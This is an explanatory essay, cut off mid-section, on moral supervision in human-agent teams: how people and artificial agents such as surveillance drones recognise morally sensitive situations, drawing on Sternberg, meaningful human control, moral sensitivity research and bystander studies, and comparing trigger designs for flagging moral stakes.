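# Moral supervision in human-agent teams: recognising morally sensitive situations and identifying what is at stake in them

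## What moral supervision is and how it differs from monitoring a task

Moral supervision means noticing that a situation has moral stakes, identifying them, and deciding whether they are serious enough to call for deliberate moral reasoning. The term comes from research on human-agent teams, in which at least one person and one artificial agent (such as a robot, drone or decision-support program) work towards a shared goal. Engineers and psychologists study such teams in firefighting, surgery, hospital triage and military operations.

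The agents often act for long stretches without a person steering each move. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why armed forces want this: the radio link to a machine may fail, events may move too fast for a remote operator, and a swarm may contain more machines than there are people to steer them. Nobody then looks at each choice as it comes up. Most choices, such as which street to fly along or when to recharge, hold no moral interest. A few affect somebody's life, privacy or freedom, and some member of the team has to pick those out.

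### Direct work, indirect work and the surveillance drone

The term goes back to van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020). *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* distinguishes direct from indirect work. Direct work (sensing, deciding and acting) brings the team closer to its goal. Indirect work makes the team better at reaching the goal without bringing it any closer. It includes standing by for a request, handing a job over to someone else, and supervision, which means watching other agents for events that require intervention without doing the work oneself.

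The two examples are surveillance drones and a surgical robot. The drones search an area for people who behave suspiciously or fit given criteria, profile them by classifying their appearance and movement, and can warn them. These tasks are direct work, while the operator who follows the drones' data feeds and announced intentions does indirect work.

Moral work can be direct or indirect. Making a moral decision, which can be right, wrong or something in between, is direct work. Moral supervision is indirect, as are value elicitation (making people's moral values explicit and transferring them to an artificial agent) and explaining the moral context to a team member who has to join in a decision. Moral supervision doesn't help the team cover the search area any sooner, so it will seem like a waste of effort to a commander who judges the team by area covered.

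### The first three of Sternberg's eight steps

Under the 2020 definition, moral supervision means identifying a situation as morally sensitive. A situation is morally sensitive when its moral dimensions are important enough to warrant moral decision-making, which takes more effort than regular decision-making. Van der Waa and colleagues divide this task into three parts: recognising the situation, identifying its moral dimensions, and deciding whether those dimensions are significant.

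They take the parts from the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who drew on research into why bystanders fail to help and asked why people so often act unethically despite years of being taught what is right. His answer is that ethical action takes eight steps, and that a failure at any one of them is usually enough to prevent it. Sternberg (2012), in *Teaching for Ethical Reasoning*, works through them with a student, John, who sees a fellow student, Bill, cheating in an exam:

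1. Recognise that something has happened that calls for a reaction. John has to see the cheating and realise that he could do something about it.
2. See the event as having an ethical side. Some students would not; for them it is fine if Bill gets away with it.
3. Decide that the ethical side is significant. John may grant that cheating is wrong and still not think it a big enough deal.
4. Take personal responsibility for finding an ethical solution. John may regard Bill as the teacher's problem.
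5. Work out which general ethical rules might apply. John may believe in a rule against cheating but not in a rule that he must report it.
6. Work out what the rule means here. John may think that one should report cheaters and realise that he could not prove anything.
7. Get ready to resist the pressures that push the other way, such as the prospect that other students will shun him as a snitch.
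8. Act.

The later steps vary a little between versions. In *Cognitive Model of Ethical Reasoning*, Sternberg's seventh step is preparing for repercussions after the act. The first three steps stay the same, and together they make up moral supervision. The second step can fail even after the first has succeeded. In an example from the same text, observers see mass killing but dismiss it as a civil war, sometimes because the perpetrators have worked hard to make it look like one.

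In a human-agent team, the fourth step becomes deciding who makes the decision, the fifth and sixth are making the moral decision itself, and the last two are part of carrying it out. This mapping of the later steps is an interpretation; Van der Waa and colleagues say only that they partly follow the model.

The model also changes when it is applied to a team instead of one student. Sternberg's second step is only to decide whether an event has an ethical dimension, but the 2020 definition requires identifying the dimensions, because a colleague who takes over a decision needs to know whether privacy or someone's physical safety is at stake. John does all eight steps himself, whereas a team can divide them among its members, so a step can be missed. If a drone flagged a situation correctly but each of two operators assumed the other was handling it, the team would fail at the fourth step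 despite faultless moral supervision.

The third step, deciding whether a moral decision is significant, is the easiest to overlook. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including privacy, freedom, safety and even comradeship. By this definition, almost everything a surveillance drone does is a moral decision, since every change of altitude changes how much it can see of the people below. The third step keeps the definition usable, because a team that stopped to deliberate each time would never finish a flight.

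### What moral supervision produces, and who can do it

A drone over a market square might, for example, pick out a man who has walked past the same doorway three times. Moral supervision involves recognising that profiling him raises a moral question, identifying what is at stake (his privacy and his freedom to move about unobserved, against the safety of everyone else in the square) and judging whether this is significant enough to stop and think. It does not settle whether to profile him. If the stakes are not significant enough, the drone carries on. Otherwise, moral decision-making follows, often after a handover in which the new decision-maker learns how far the task has got, what the threats are and what else in the context matters.

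The drone also carries on if nobody is supervising. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that when the human misses a moral decision, the artificial agent makes it implicitly. Unless the supervisor kept a record, someone reviewing the flight afterwards cannot tell whether the supervisor considered the situation and judged it "not significant" or simply missed it.

Supervising and deciding are hard to tell apart when one person does both, as when an operator spots civilians and sends the drone higher within seconds. The distinction matters when different team members can do the two jobs, and van der Waa and colleagues classify agents by which jobs they can do. They explicitly assume that people can do both. An ordinary artificial agent can do neither. A full artificial moral agent can do both alone, which they think will not be achievable in the short term, if ever. A partial artificial moral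 agent is unable to do one or both jobs alone but can support someone who does them.

The partial category is broad. It includes a program that flags sensitive situations and leaves every decision to a person, as well as one that detects no such situations itself but can explain the moral context once a person has interrupted it. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) defines a narrower category. In its scheme, an agent with a limited model of moral values can identify a morally salient decision but not resolve it, so it is in effect only a moral supervisor. An agent with a complete model can do both.

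### Meaningful human control

The usual reason for keeping people in this work is meaningful human control, the requirement that people stay in control of, and so morally responsible for, what artificial agents do. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it its main philosophical account. The paper begins by explaining why having a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person may influence some parts of the process but not the parts that matter most morally. Or they may know too little, as when their whole job is to press a button when a light comes on.

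They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Tracing requires that one can follow any outcome back to at least one person in the chain from design to use. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, breaks tracking down into identifying the relevant reasons, assessing how significant each one is, and acting on their overall balance. The first two come very close to moral supervision, and it is hard to see how a team without it could satisfy the tracking condition except by luck.

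Moral supervision also has to happen in time. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues adopted a NATO research group's requirement that people be able to make informed choices early enough to influence what the system does. If a flag reaches the operator after the drone has profiled the man, it is too late for the operator to prevent the profiling.

Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that under meaningful human control people make all the moral decisions, though a machine may carry out a decision that people took beforehand. They also count a decision to refrain, or to delegate to another decision-maker, as a moral decision. On that reading, a drone that chooses which situations to pass to its operator has already made moral decisions, mostly by not alerting the operator. Yet in the same chapter they recommend a design in which the machine recognises moral sensitivity and leaves the decisions to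 a person, which they call a helpful "light form of moral agency". The two positions are hard to reconcile, and calling moral supervision indirect work, as in 2020, removes the conflict only by definition.

### Two kinds of watching

Much of what people call human oversight of AI is task monitoring, which means watching other agents' work for events that require intervention for the sake of the task. Van der Waa and colleagues call this work supervision. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes how oversight is commonly understood, as individuals actively supervising AI systems, with procedures for monitoring performance and mechanisms for dealing with anomalies. Task monitoring is easy to confuse with moral supervision. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone and had to choose safe responses to critical situations such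 as bad weather. The argument for having a human overseer is that a person can bear genuine moral responsibility, but bad weather is the kind of event that a task monitor looks for.

A surveillance flight can raise a moral problem that task monitoring does not detect. The drone covers its area on schedule, keeps its link, holds its altitude and profiles a passer-by who has done nothing. Because profiling is one of its assigned tasks, the log records a completed task and the task monitor correctly reports no fault.

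| | Task monitoring | Moral supervision |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an event | A departure from the plan: a lost link, a storm, a drone off its route | A fact that bears on what ought to be done, even if everything is going to plan |
| Standard | The task goal and its targets | Human values, some of them written down as rules |
| Signal in the task data | Usually present | Often absent |
| Who may be harmed | Mostly the team and its mission | Often people outside the team |
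| Feedback after a miss | The task stalls or fails | Often none |
| Agreement among competent observers | High where the targets are clear | Lower, above all on significance |

These are tendencies, and the evidence for them is of uneven quality. The difference in standard is the best supported, at least conceptually. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) separated compliance with ethical guidelines (explicit laws, codes of conduct and rules of engagement) from compliance with moral values. People can stay within the law and still be disrespectful, dishonest or disloyal. Because values can't be looked up the way guidelines can, van der Waa and colleagues suggest asking people whether they found their team's behaviour appropriate. Similarly, Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) treat subjective, normative and moral control as three separately measurable components of meaningful human control.

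*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) offers indirect evidence on whether task data show how a team handles moral decisions. In the experiment, 72 people worked with two agents in simulated firefighting. The agents differed only in how readily they kept moral decisions for themselves. One passed about 71% of decisions to the person, and the other about 19%. The share of victims rescued ranged from 82% to 100% and did not differ between the two agents. Participants nevertheless trusted the morals of the more autonomous agent less, and measured human control over it was lower, though only 53% of participants noticed the difference between the agents. The rescue figures alone would not have revealed that difference. However, the researchers had tuned the tasks so that almost everyone could finish them, which left little room for rescue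 rates to differ, so the result illustrates the point more than it proves it.

The passer-by is outside the team, cannot communicate with it and may never learn that a drone has classified him. In surgery, the person at risk is also the object of the task, so the instruments in theatre detect much of any harm, but not all of it. Van der Waa and colleagues imagine a surgical robot that is aware of a complication the doctor is about to remedy. The remedy would reduce the patient's quality of life so much that it conflicts with wishes the patient had expressed earlier. Every reading on the screen could improve even though the operation overrides those wishes.

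A team is unlikely to hear of a miss if the person who suffers from it is outside the team. The nearest evidence on how people respond when consequences are delayed or go unheard comes from a simulation of pandemic triage, in which ambulance nurses played the doctor and worked with an artificial agent. Van der Waa and colleagues found that the nurses felt in control of the team's moral conduct when consequences became noticeable quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when consequences came much later. This finding concerns how the nurses felt, not how many sensitive situations they caught. Still, it suggests a bias in what experience teaches. Operators notice a false alarm at once, because the drone stops and somebody has to deal with it, but nothing alerts them to a miss. An operator who learns only from such experience will therefore tend to flag less.

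Kozlovski argues that weighing reasons against each other does not always identify a single best course of action, so two careful people can disagree without either being mistaken. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters fire from the roof of a small apartment building that may have families inside, and the soldiers can destroy the building, approach it or withdraw. The principles of distinction (between combatants and non-combatants) and proportionality give little guidance, but nobody would dispute that the case is morally sensitive. People who disagree completely about what to do can still agree that the case needs thought, and moral supervision only has to establish that it does. The disagreements that trouble a supervisor are about whether less extreme cases are morally sensitive at all, such as the man at the doorway, where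 one operator sees routine security work and another an intrusion.

One possible objection is that the contrast depends entirely on a badly written task. If the task includes a target such as "no profiling without a match to the criteria", or a ban on low flight over civilians, the task monitor will catch the breach. Much of this is right. *Meaningful human control* (2021) requires every system to have an explicit moral operational design domain, which van Diggelen and colleagues describe as the set of conditions in which a system, given its design, operates acceptably. Their example is Goalkeeper, a naval anti-missile gun that fires autonomously only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where the targets are clear and falling debris does less harm. People can write rules for whatever they can foresee, and a task monitor can check many of those rules.

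Moral supervision is still needed for situations that nobody foresaw, and there will always be some. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that the earlier people make a moral decision, the less accurate their picture of the context in which it will apply. A rule about civilians also helps only if somebody notices that the figures on the screen are civilians, or that the rule no longer fits the situation.

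### Whether one person can do one without the other

The argument for separating moral supervision from task monitoring is that it reduces the operator's workload. An operator who does both has to follow every drone's progress and also judge each intended action morally, and van der Waa and colleagues expect the operator's understanding to suffer as the number of drones grows. One of their four patterns for dividing the work therefore takes task monitoring away from the human, who then watches only for moral sensitivity. When the human interrupts, the artificial agent explains the situation. Sternberg gives some indirect support for this division, since people can fail at the first step by being too "busy" to take in that someone needs help. A human who isn't also monitoring the task might be more likely to notice.

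However, moral stakes are often visible only to someone who follows the task. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a drone that is surveying an area at low altitude, as the operation plan prescribes, when civilians appear. The human must then choose between keeping the drone low for a thorough inspection and sending it higher to protect the civilians' privacy. To recognise this choice, the human must know several facts about the task: that the drone is flying low, why the plan requires this, and what the drone can see from that height. In the same chapter, they stress that moral judgment in military settings needs a thorough understanding of context, because small changes in context can overturn the assessment.

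*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) makes a related point using situation awareness, which human-factors researchers divide into perceiving a situation, comprehending what it means for one's goals and decisions, and projecting what may come next. A morally disengaged operator, who no longer treats the work as a moral matter, might perceive a situation without comprehending what it means. The source concerns disengagement, but anyone relieved of the task risks the same failure, and could see figures in a street without knowing that the drone is about to profile one of them.

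Another weakness of the pattern without task monitoring is that the agent gives its explanation only after the human has interrupted. The explanation can help the human make the decision, but it comes too late to help them notice that a decision is needed. Yet the pattern still requires the human to predict morally sensitive decisions in time, and prediction is the most demanding level of situation awareness. The 2020 paper concedes that moral supervision alone may strain people as much as moral supervision and task monitoring together, which would severely limit the pattern's use. It does not measure either workload, since it proposes the patterns and leaves their evaluation to later work.

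On balance, moral supervision and task monitoring are different jobs, but they can be only partly separated in practice. A moral supervisor watches for different events than a task monitor does and judges them by different standards, so doing one job well is no evidence of doing the other at all. But both need much of the same understanding of the situation. A team can safely relieve the moral supervisor of the duty to fix things when a drone drifts off course or loses its link. That would save real effort, though probably less than the pattern suggests, because most of the effort of watching goes into keeping up with what is going on.

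### Two meanings of "moral sensitivity"

The literature uses "moral sensitivity" in two ways. In psychology, it is an ability that people have to varying degrees. City Tech OpenLab's *Ethical Reasoning* lists a 2007 article by Jordan on how to measure this ability, described in the title as the first step toward a moral action. In research on human-agent teams, moral sensitivity is a property of situations. Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting agents predicted the "moral sensitivity" of each situation on a scale from zero to six, using features such as the number of victims and the temperature, and passed the decision to the human when the predicted score exceeded a threshold. Van der Waa and colleagues also refer to assessing a situation's moral sensitivity.

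Because the term has two meanings, "moral sensitivity was low" could mean either that a firefighter overlooked what was at stake or that hardly anything was at stake. From here on, moral sensitivity means the ability of a human or artificial agent to pick out morally relevant features, which are facts that bear on what ought to be done, such as a victim being inside the building. The number that rates how much is at stake in a situation is its sensitivity score. An operator with high moral sensitivity may spend a whole shift on situations that score close to zero.

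## How people notice, or fail to notice, that a situation is a moral one

Robert Sternberg, whose first three steps make up moral supervision, tested the recognition step on his own students. He told the 17 undergraduates in his leadership seminar that he was very proud of himself. He said he had felt underpaid for a consulting trip on ethical leadership, and then discovered that he could claim his expenses twice, once from the organisation that invited him and once from his university. He waited for the students to protest, but nobody objected, then or later in the lesson, until he asked outright whether anyone saw something wrong.

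Sternberg tells the story in ASCD's *Ethics* (2011), an article for an association of educators. Many students felt embarrassed. Others said they had thought it was a joke or had assumed that a teacher must have a good reason, and some argued that he was entitled to the money if he could get away with it. The students had been studying leadership, including ethics, for months, yet Sternberg concludes that at least some of them failed to recognise unethical behaviour right in front of them.

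The silence alone doesn't support that conclusion. A student who saw the problem but feared for their grade would also have kept quiet, and Sternberg lists that fear among the possible reasons. Students who thought he was joking had probably noticed that the claim would be wrong if he meant it. The students most likely to have missed the moral problem are those who saw the claim as a clever way to get fair pay for hard work, but they may have considered the ethics and agreed with him. Sternberg gives no count of the answers and had no comparison group, and the students explained themselves only after a question that revealed the point. The episode does show that months of discussing ethics don't guarantee that anyone will speak up.

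### Moral sensitivity and its measurement

Psychologists had separated noticing from judging well before this. In the 1980s James Rest divided moral action into four components. Moral sensitivity is being aware of how one's actions affect others and of the responses available. Moral judgement is working out which response is most justified, moral motivation is putting that response ahead of other things one wants, and moral character is persisting in carrying it out. Sensitivity comes first logically, but Rest and his colleagues later stressed that the components have no fixed order in time. For example, an operator may notice a second person on the screen only while deliberating about the first.

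Researchers have studied moral judgement far more than moral sensitivity, partly because good tests of judgement were available earlier. According to Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, moral judgement explains only about 10–15% of the variance in moral behaviour (a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4). How well people reason about moral problems is therefore a fairly weak predictor of what they will do. The remaining variance cannot all be attributed to sensitivity, because motivation, character, circumstances and measurement error contribute to it.

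Jordan reviewed 14 instruments for measuring moral sensitivity in adults. In most of them, researchers plant ethical issues in a realistic case, respondents say what they think matters in it, and coders check which of the issues they mention. In one of the oldest, the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, dental students observe a professional interaction, take the dentist's part and explain what they would recommend. Raters listen for whether the students raise points such as the patient's competence to decide and ability to afford the treatment.

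People tend to miss many of the moral issues in a situation. In one study, 111 television viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and then gave what they thought was an interview about their opinions of TV news. They mentioned about half of the story's general characteristics, but on average only 3.6 of 11 ethical issues and 1.7 of the 6 parties affected by those issues. In another study, 281 medical students in their first three years listed the ethical issues in a case. The number of technical medical issues they mentioned rose with each year of training, but the number of ethical issues peaked in the second year, and third-year students found no more than first-years did.

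Different raters mostly agree when they score the same answers on these tests; for the dental test, the correlation between them was 0.87. The stability of scores over time is much less certain. Only four of the 14 instruments had a retest, and only two of those gave adequate results, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.65 over about two weeks. A team that picked its moral supervisors by these tests would therefore be relying on scores that might change within two weeks. Jordan considers validity the weakest area, because many things that should correlate with moral sensitivity don't do so consistently. Ethics teaching raised scores in some studies and made no difference in others. In a study of marketing researchers, those with formal ethics education scored lower. The most consistent findings are about the situation rather than the person, with people noticing more when the potential harm is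 greater.

The instruments also differ in whether respondents know what is being tested. The dental students know that the test is about ethics, and the medical students were told to list ethical issues, but nine of the instruments conceal their purpose. Jordan explains that disclosure removes the step of labelling the situation as a moral one and leaves only the interpretation that follows. An ordinary drone operator is like an unprompted respondent. A designated moral supervisor is somewhere between prompted and unprompted, because the job description is a constant reminder to look for moral issues but nothing signals when one arises.

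### Seeing the situation before judging it

Some philosophers had complained for decades that ethics starts too late, after somebody has already noticed a moral problem. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch imagines a mother-in-law who behaves impeccably towards her son's wife but privately finds her common and juvenile. Suspecting that she is being snobbish and jealous, the mother-in-law deliberately looks again, and gradually comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Her behaviour never changes, but Murdoch insists that she has done something morally important by attending to her daughter-in-law more justly.

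In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994), Lawrence Blum shows how people can fail to notice that a situation is a moral one. In one example, John and Joan are sitting on an underground train near a woman who is standing with heavy shopping bags. Joan sees that the woman is uncomfortable, but John, though aware of her, does not, so the question of offering his seat never occurs to him. He may hold excellent principles about helping strangers and be good at applying them, but they can't guide him here until he notices her discomfort. In a harder example, a taxi drives past a black woman and her child and stops for Tim, a white man, who gets in with relief. Nothing seems wrong to Tim. He has to recognise that the driver's choice may have been racist before he can judge it.

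Barbara Herman reached a similar conclusion starting from Kant's ethics. Kant's test is whether everyone could act on the principle behind an action, but it works only if the principle already describes the action in morally relevant terms. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985), Herman argues that people must bring prior knowledge to the test in the form of "rules of moral salience", which they acquire in their upbringing. These rules pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention, such as that an action would deceive or injure somebody, but don't tell people what to do. This account leaves more room for instruction than Murdoch's, because a community can examine and correct its rules of salience.

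It remains open whether "perception" is meant literally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* covers a more ambitious thesis, that seeing can justify moral beliefs just as seeing a cat on a mat justifies believing it is there. Moral supervision doesn't depend on that thesis. In practice, it matters more which abilities people use to notice what is morally salient. *Seeing Wrongness* (2024) examines the proposal that this sensitivity comes from trained perceptual attention, and argues that cognitive processes explain most of it. If so, good eyesight and a good screen would help John less than knowing what to expect of a person carrying heavy bags.

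### Constructing an issue as moral

Scott Sonenshein (2007) rejected the assumption, shared by all these accounts, that the moral stakes are already present for a person to see or miss. In his sensemaking-intuition model, workplace events are usually too ambiguous to have one obvious meaning, so employees first construct an issue out of them, guided by what they expect, what they want and how their colleagues talk. They then judge the issue they have constructed quickly and intuitively, and afterwards produce reasons to explain and justify that judgement.

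The second half of the model draws on Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), which argues that people mostly use moral reasoning to defend judgements they have already made by intuition. An experiment by Wheatley and Haidt (2005) suggests that intuition can also cause false alarms, in which people see a moral issue where there is none. They hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, then had them read about a student representative who chose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. Participants rated his conduct as more wrong when the text contained the word, and some struggled to explain why, saying for instance that he seemed to be up to something. The result calls for caution because later work found that unrelated disgust has little or no general effect on moral judgement.

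McHugh and colleagues (2021) propose that classing something as moral is a skill, which people learn while pursuing other goals. Context influences this skill, and repetition makes it habitual and reliable. On this view, an operator who had classed a thousand passers-by as routine would have practised not seeing a moral question.

The constructionist view makes it hard to say what missing a moral issue would mean. If an issue becomes moral only when somebody constructs it as such, John has missed nothing on the train. Those who build the tests face the same problem in practice. Jordan finds few explicit definitions of a moral issue in the field, and most researchers draw up their lists from expert opinion or professional codes, so a "missed" issue is one that the experts or the code would have included.

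The two views can be combined. The woman's arms ache however John interprets the scene, so he can be wrong about her discomfort. Whether that discomfort counts as a moral matter or just as part of travelling by train depends more on the habits of the people present. Sonenshein's account better explains why two operators watching the same footage flag different things, while Blum's explains how one of them can be mistaken.

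### Whether moral words stand out

If noticing resembles seeing, moral content might be easier to see than other content. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) claimed to have found this in *The moral pop-out effect*. Their participants saw strings of letters for a few hundredths of a second and judged whether each was a word. They were right more often about moral words, such as "kill" and "should", than about non-moral words of similar length and frequency, such as "die" and "could". People sometimes describe this result as faster detection, but the study measured accuracy.

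People recognise briefly shown moral words modestly more often than other words. In Gantman and Van Bavel's *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016), 79 students recognised 63% of moral words and 58% of the others at an exposure of 40 milliseconds. In a second experiment with 85 students, the figures were 75% and 67% at 40 to 60 milliseconds. The gap disappeared at shorter exposures, where people saw almost nothing, and at longer ones, where they saw almost everything.

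Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, accepted the result but not the explanation. Moral words are related to one another, unlike the comparison words. Reading "crime" makes "guilty" easier to retrieve from memory, just as reading "doctor" does for "nurse". This has nothing to do with vision or morality. If that is the cause, any set of related words should stand out. Firestone and Scholl ran the task with clothing words, such as "robe" and "slippers", and then with transport words, and found the same kind of advantage each time.

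Gantman and Van Bavel replied that similar results can come from different processes. They also pointed out that Firestone and Scholl had not randomly assigned people to the moral and clothing versions, and had reported the averages that would reveal priming for clothing and transport but had left them out for morality. Gantman and Van Bavel checked the first trial, before any moral word could have primed another, and maintain that priming can't fully explain the results. They concede that their method can't fully separate seeing a word from having it ready in memory.

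Their evidence that motives drive the effect is weaker. The advantage for moral words was larger among students who had just read that a killer was still at large than among those who had read of his arrest, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. In the first experiment, which used wanted posters instead of a news story, they added 40 participants after analysing the first 39, which makes a chance finding more likely.

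Brain recordings haven't settled whether morality alters early perception. *Automatic detection of moral information* reports an early response to immoral stimuli, whether or not they mattered to the participant's task, but no such response to moral ones. *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing* found early recognition of moral words only in people who were highly sensitive to the suffering of others. *Morality extracted under crowding impairs face identification* also describes the question as unsettled. The answer matters less for moral supervision than it might seem, because the experiments use stimuli whose moral meaning is already clear, such as the word "kill". Someone who sees a figure in a doorway through a drone's camera has to work out the moral meaning, which is the hardest part of recognition and which these experiments don't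 test.

### Ethical fading and the business frame

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick describe a form of self-deception they named ethical fading, in which people stop noticing the moral aspects of a decision and see it as purely practical. Euphemisms contribute to it, and so does repetition, because each small step looks much like the one before.

Jordan opens her review with the Ford Pinto, a small car sold in the 1970s whose petrol tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle struck it from behind at more than 30 miles an hour. Ford's recall coordinator studied the reports, including photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for human life had kept him awake at night when he started the job, but that it had faded as he went on. By his own account, neither professional standards nor the law gave him reason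 to blame himself. He knew the facts but had lost the sense that they called for anything beyond the usual procedure.

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) used a laboratory dilemma about industrial pollution to study how people frame a decision. Jordan reports that people who saw it as an ethical decision were more likely to cooperate than those who saw it as a business, personal, environmental or legal one. The experimenters also found that the threat of a weak penalty could make people less cooperative than no penalty, apparently because it encouraged them to calculate costs. A small fine or performance target meant to protect a moral value could therefore have the opposite effect.

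Using words to make people see a situation as a moral one has proved harder. Butterfield, Trevino and Weaver (2000) gave 291 competitive intelligence practitioners, who gather information about rival firms, one of two scenarios and asked which issues the main character would consider important. They presented the study as one about decision-making in competitive settings. Some versions used morally loaded words such as "integrity" and "misrepresentation", while others used neutral language. The size of the consequences also varied. Two coders then recorded whether each answer mentioned an ethical or legal issue.

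Larger consequences (standardised effect 0.26) and the belief that other people would agree the act was wrong (0.28) made such mentions more likely. The moral wording had no significant effect across the scenarios. Jordan suggests that a few words may have been too weak to establish a frame. The experiment does not show whether months in a job with its own vocabulary can establish one, as the Ford coordinator's account implies, but it gives reason not to expect much from renaming an alert.

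### Moral disengagement and bystanders

Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people with ordinary moral standards avoid applying them to their own conduct. They may tell themselves that a harmful act serves a worthy cause, give it a harmless name, compare it with something worse, shift responsibility to a superior or spread it over a group, play down the consequences, or blame or dehumanise the victim. In an experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975), students set the strength of what they believed were electric shocks for people whose decisions they were supervising. They chose stronger shocks after overhearing a degrading description of those people.

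Only part of this is a failure to notice. A soldier who shifts responsibility to his commander may know that the order raises a moral question. Harmless-sounding names and dehumanisation take effect earlier, because someone who sees "tracks" on a display instead of people may never notice that there is anything to excuse.

Bibb Latané and John Darley, whose research on bystanders was Sternberg's starting point, showed how the presence of others can block recognition. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), male students were filling in questionnaires in a waiting room when smoke began to come through a vent. Eighteen of the 24 students who sat alone reported it within six minutes, but only one of the 10 did who sat with two confederates who glanced at the smoke and carried on writing. Somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups made up of three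 genuine participants. If each participant had acted independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone (75%), about 98% of such groups would have produced a report.

Students who were with others were slower even to notice the smoke. Within five seconds, 63% of those alone had noticed it, compared with 26% of those in company, probably because people among strangers keep their eyes on their own work. Those who never reported the smoke had explained it away as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each saw that the others looked calm and concluded that nothing was wrong, and his own calm led them to the same conclusion. Because smoke is primarily a danger to oneself, the experiment bears on how people recognise that something calls for a reaction, and only by extension on how they recognise moral stakes.

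A companion experiment by the same researchers isolated a different cause. Participants sat in separate rooms, talked over an intercom and heard one of the group apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Participants couldn't see one another, so other people's calm expressions couldn't have influenced them, and probably few doubted that something was wrong. Those who held back did so because they thought someone else would act, which is a failure at Sternberg's fourth step.

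The two causes call for different remedies in a human-agent team. Naming one person as responsible addresses the second but does little about the first, since that person can still take reassurance from colleagues who seem unconcerned. The drone may add to that reassurance. None of these participants was in a room with a machine, but an operator who believes that the drone would have flagged anything serious could easily take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, as the students did when the others looked unconcerned.

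## How an artificial agent can be made to notice moral stakes

A drone operator can take the absence of an alert as reassurance only if the drone would have raised one in a morally sensitive situation. To do so, the drone needs a trigger, which is a condition that interrupts ordinary decision-making and either starts moral reasoning or passes the situation to a person. Triggers differ in what they take as input, and each type tends to miss particular kinds of situation.

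| Trigger | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared list | The type of action the agent is about to take | Look it up in a list that people drew up in advance | A pause or handover before every listed action | Stakes in an action that nobody listed |
| Failed plan or norm conflict | The agent's goal, beliefs, plans and written norms | Check whether a usable plan remains and whether the norms are compatible | A search for new options to compare ethically | A harmful plan that works and breaks no written norm |
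| Learned score | Features of the situation, or a text about it | Apply a model fitted to human ratings | A number or label, compared with a threshold | Features absent from the input, and stakes the raters overlooked |
| Question at every step | The task, its history and the proposed action | Ask a language model whether anything moral is at stake | A yes or no, usually with a reason | Harm that the description hides |
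| Uncertainty or disagreement | Answers from several models, or repeated answers from one | Measure how far the answers diverge | A flag when they diverge widely | An error that all the models share |

### Declared lists

In the pattern that leaves every moral decision to people, van der Waa and colleagues let the surveillance drones fly largely on their own, because they count only two of the drones' actions, profiling and warning, as moral decisions. A person watches for these actions, but a drone could apply the same list itself by pausing before either one, without any moral understanding. People can also read and debate the list before the flight, which is harder with a trigger a machine has learned.

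Whoever writes the list decides in advance what matters. Deciding where to search isn't on it, yet a drone that keeps returning to one neighbourhood puts the residents under more surveillance than other people, even if it profiles none of them. The list also wouldn't have helped the civilians who appeared beneath a low-flying drone in the earlier example, because that drone was only searching.

A step that hardly looks like an action can also have moral stakes. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention a system that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, which may lead people further down the chain to use force. A list of action types would miss this step because sorting looks like sensing. They also compare a guided torpedo, which only carries out a decision that people made at launch, with an unmanned vessel programmed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. The vessel's list would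 surely include "neutralise", but by the time the vessel reaches that action, it has already classified the contact as a threat, which is the contested judgement.

### Failed plans and conflicting norms

*Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that chooses from a library of plans, with unmanned aircraft as the main example. These plans are treated as acceptable as long as they work. When no usable plan is left, the agent obtains new options, each labelled with the ethical concerns it raises, such as danger to people or damage to property. It then compares the options using a ranking of those concerns that people set beforehand. Because every step is explicit, the researchers could prove that the agent picks the most ethical option available, given its beliefs.

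This design saves effort because the agent deliberates only when its plan fails. But like task monitoring, it misses moral problems that don't disrupt the plan. An aircraft that could no longer reach its runway would start comparing places to land, whereas a drone that profiles an innocent passer-by would never start moral reasoning, because its plan is still working.

A trigger that fires when norms conflict covers some of these cases. If the drone is instructed to inspect a street thoroughly and also to protect civilians' privacy, the two instructions conflict as soon as people appear, even if the flight is going to plan. But the trigger works only if someone has written down both norms and the drone recognises that the figures below are civilians.

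### Learned scores

A score fitted to human ratings, like the one the firefighting agents used, can respond to combinations of features that nobody thought to list, but only if those features are in its input. If the input consists of the number of victims and the temperature, training can't make the score respond to a resident's refusal to leave.

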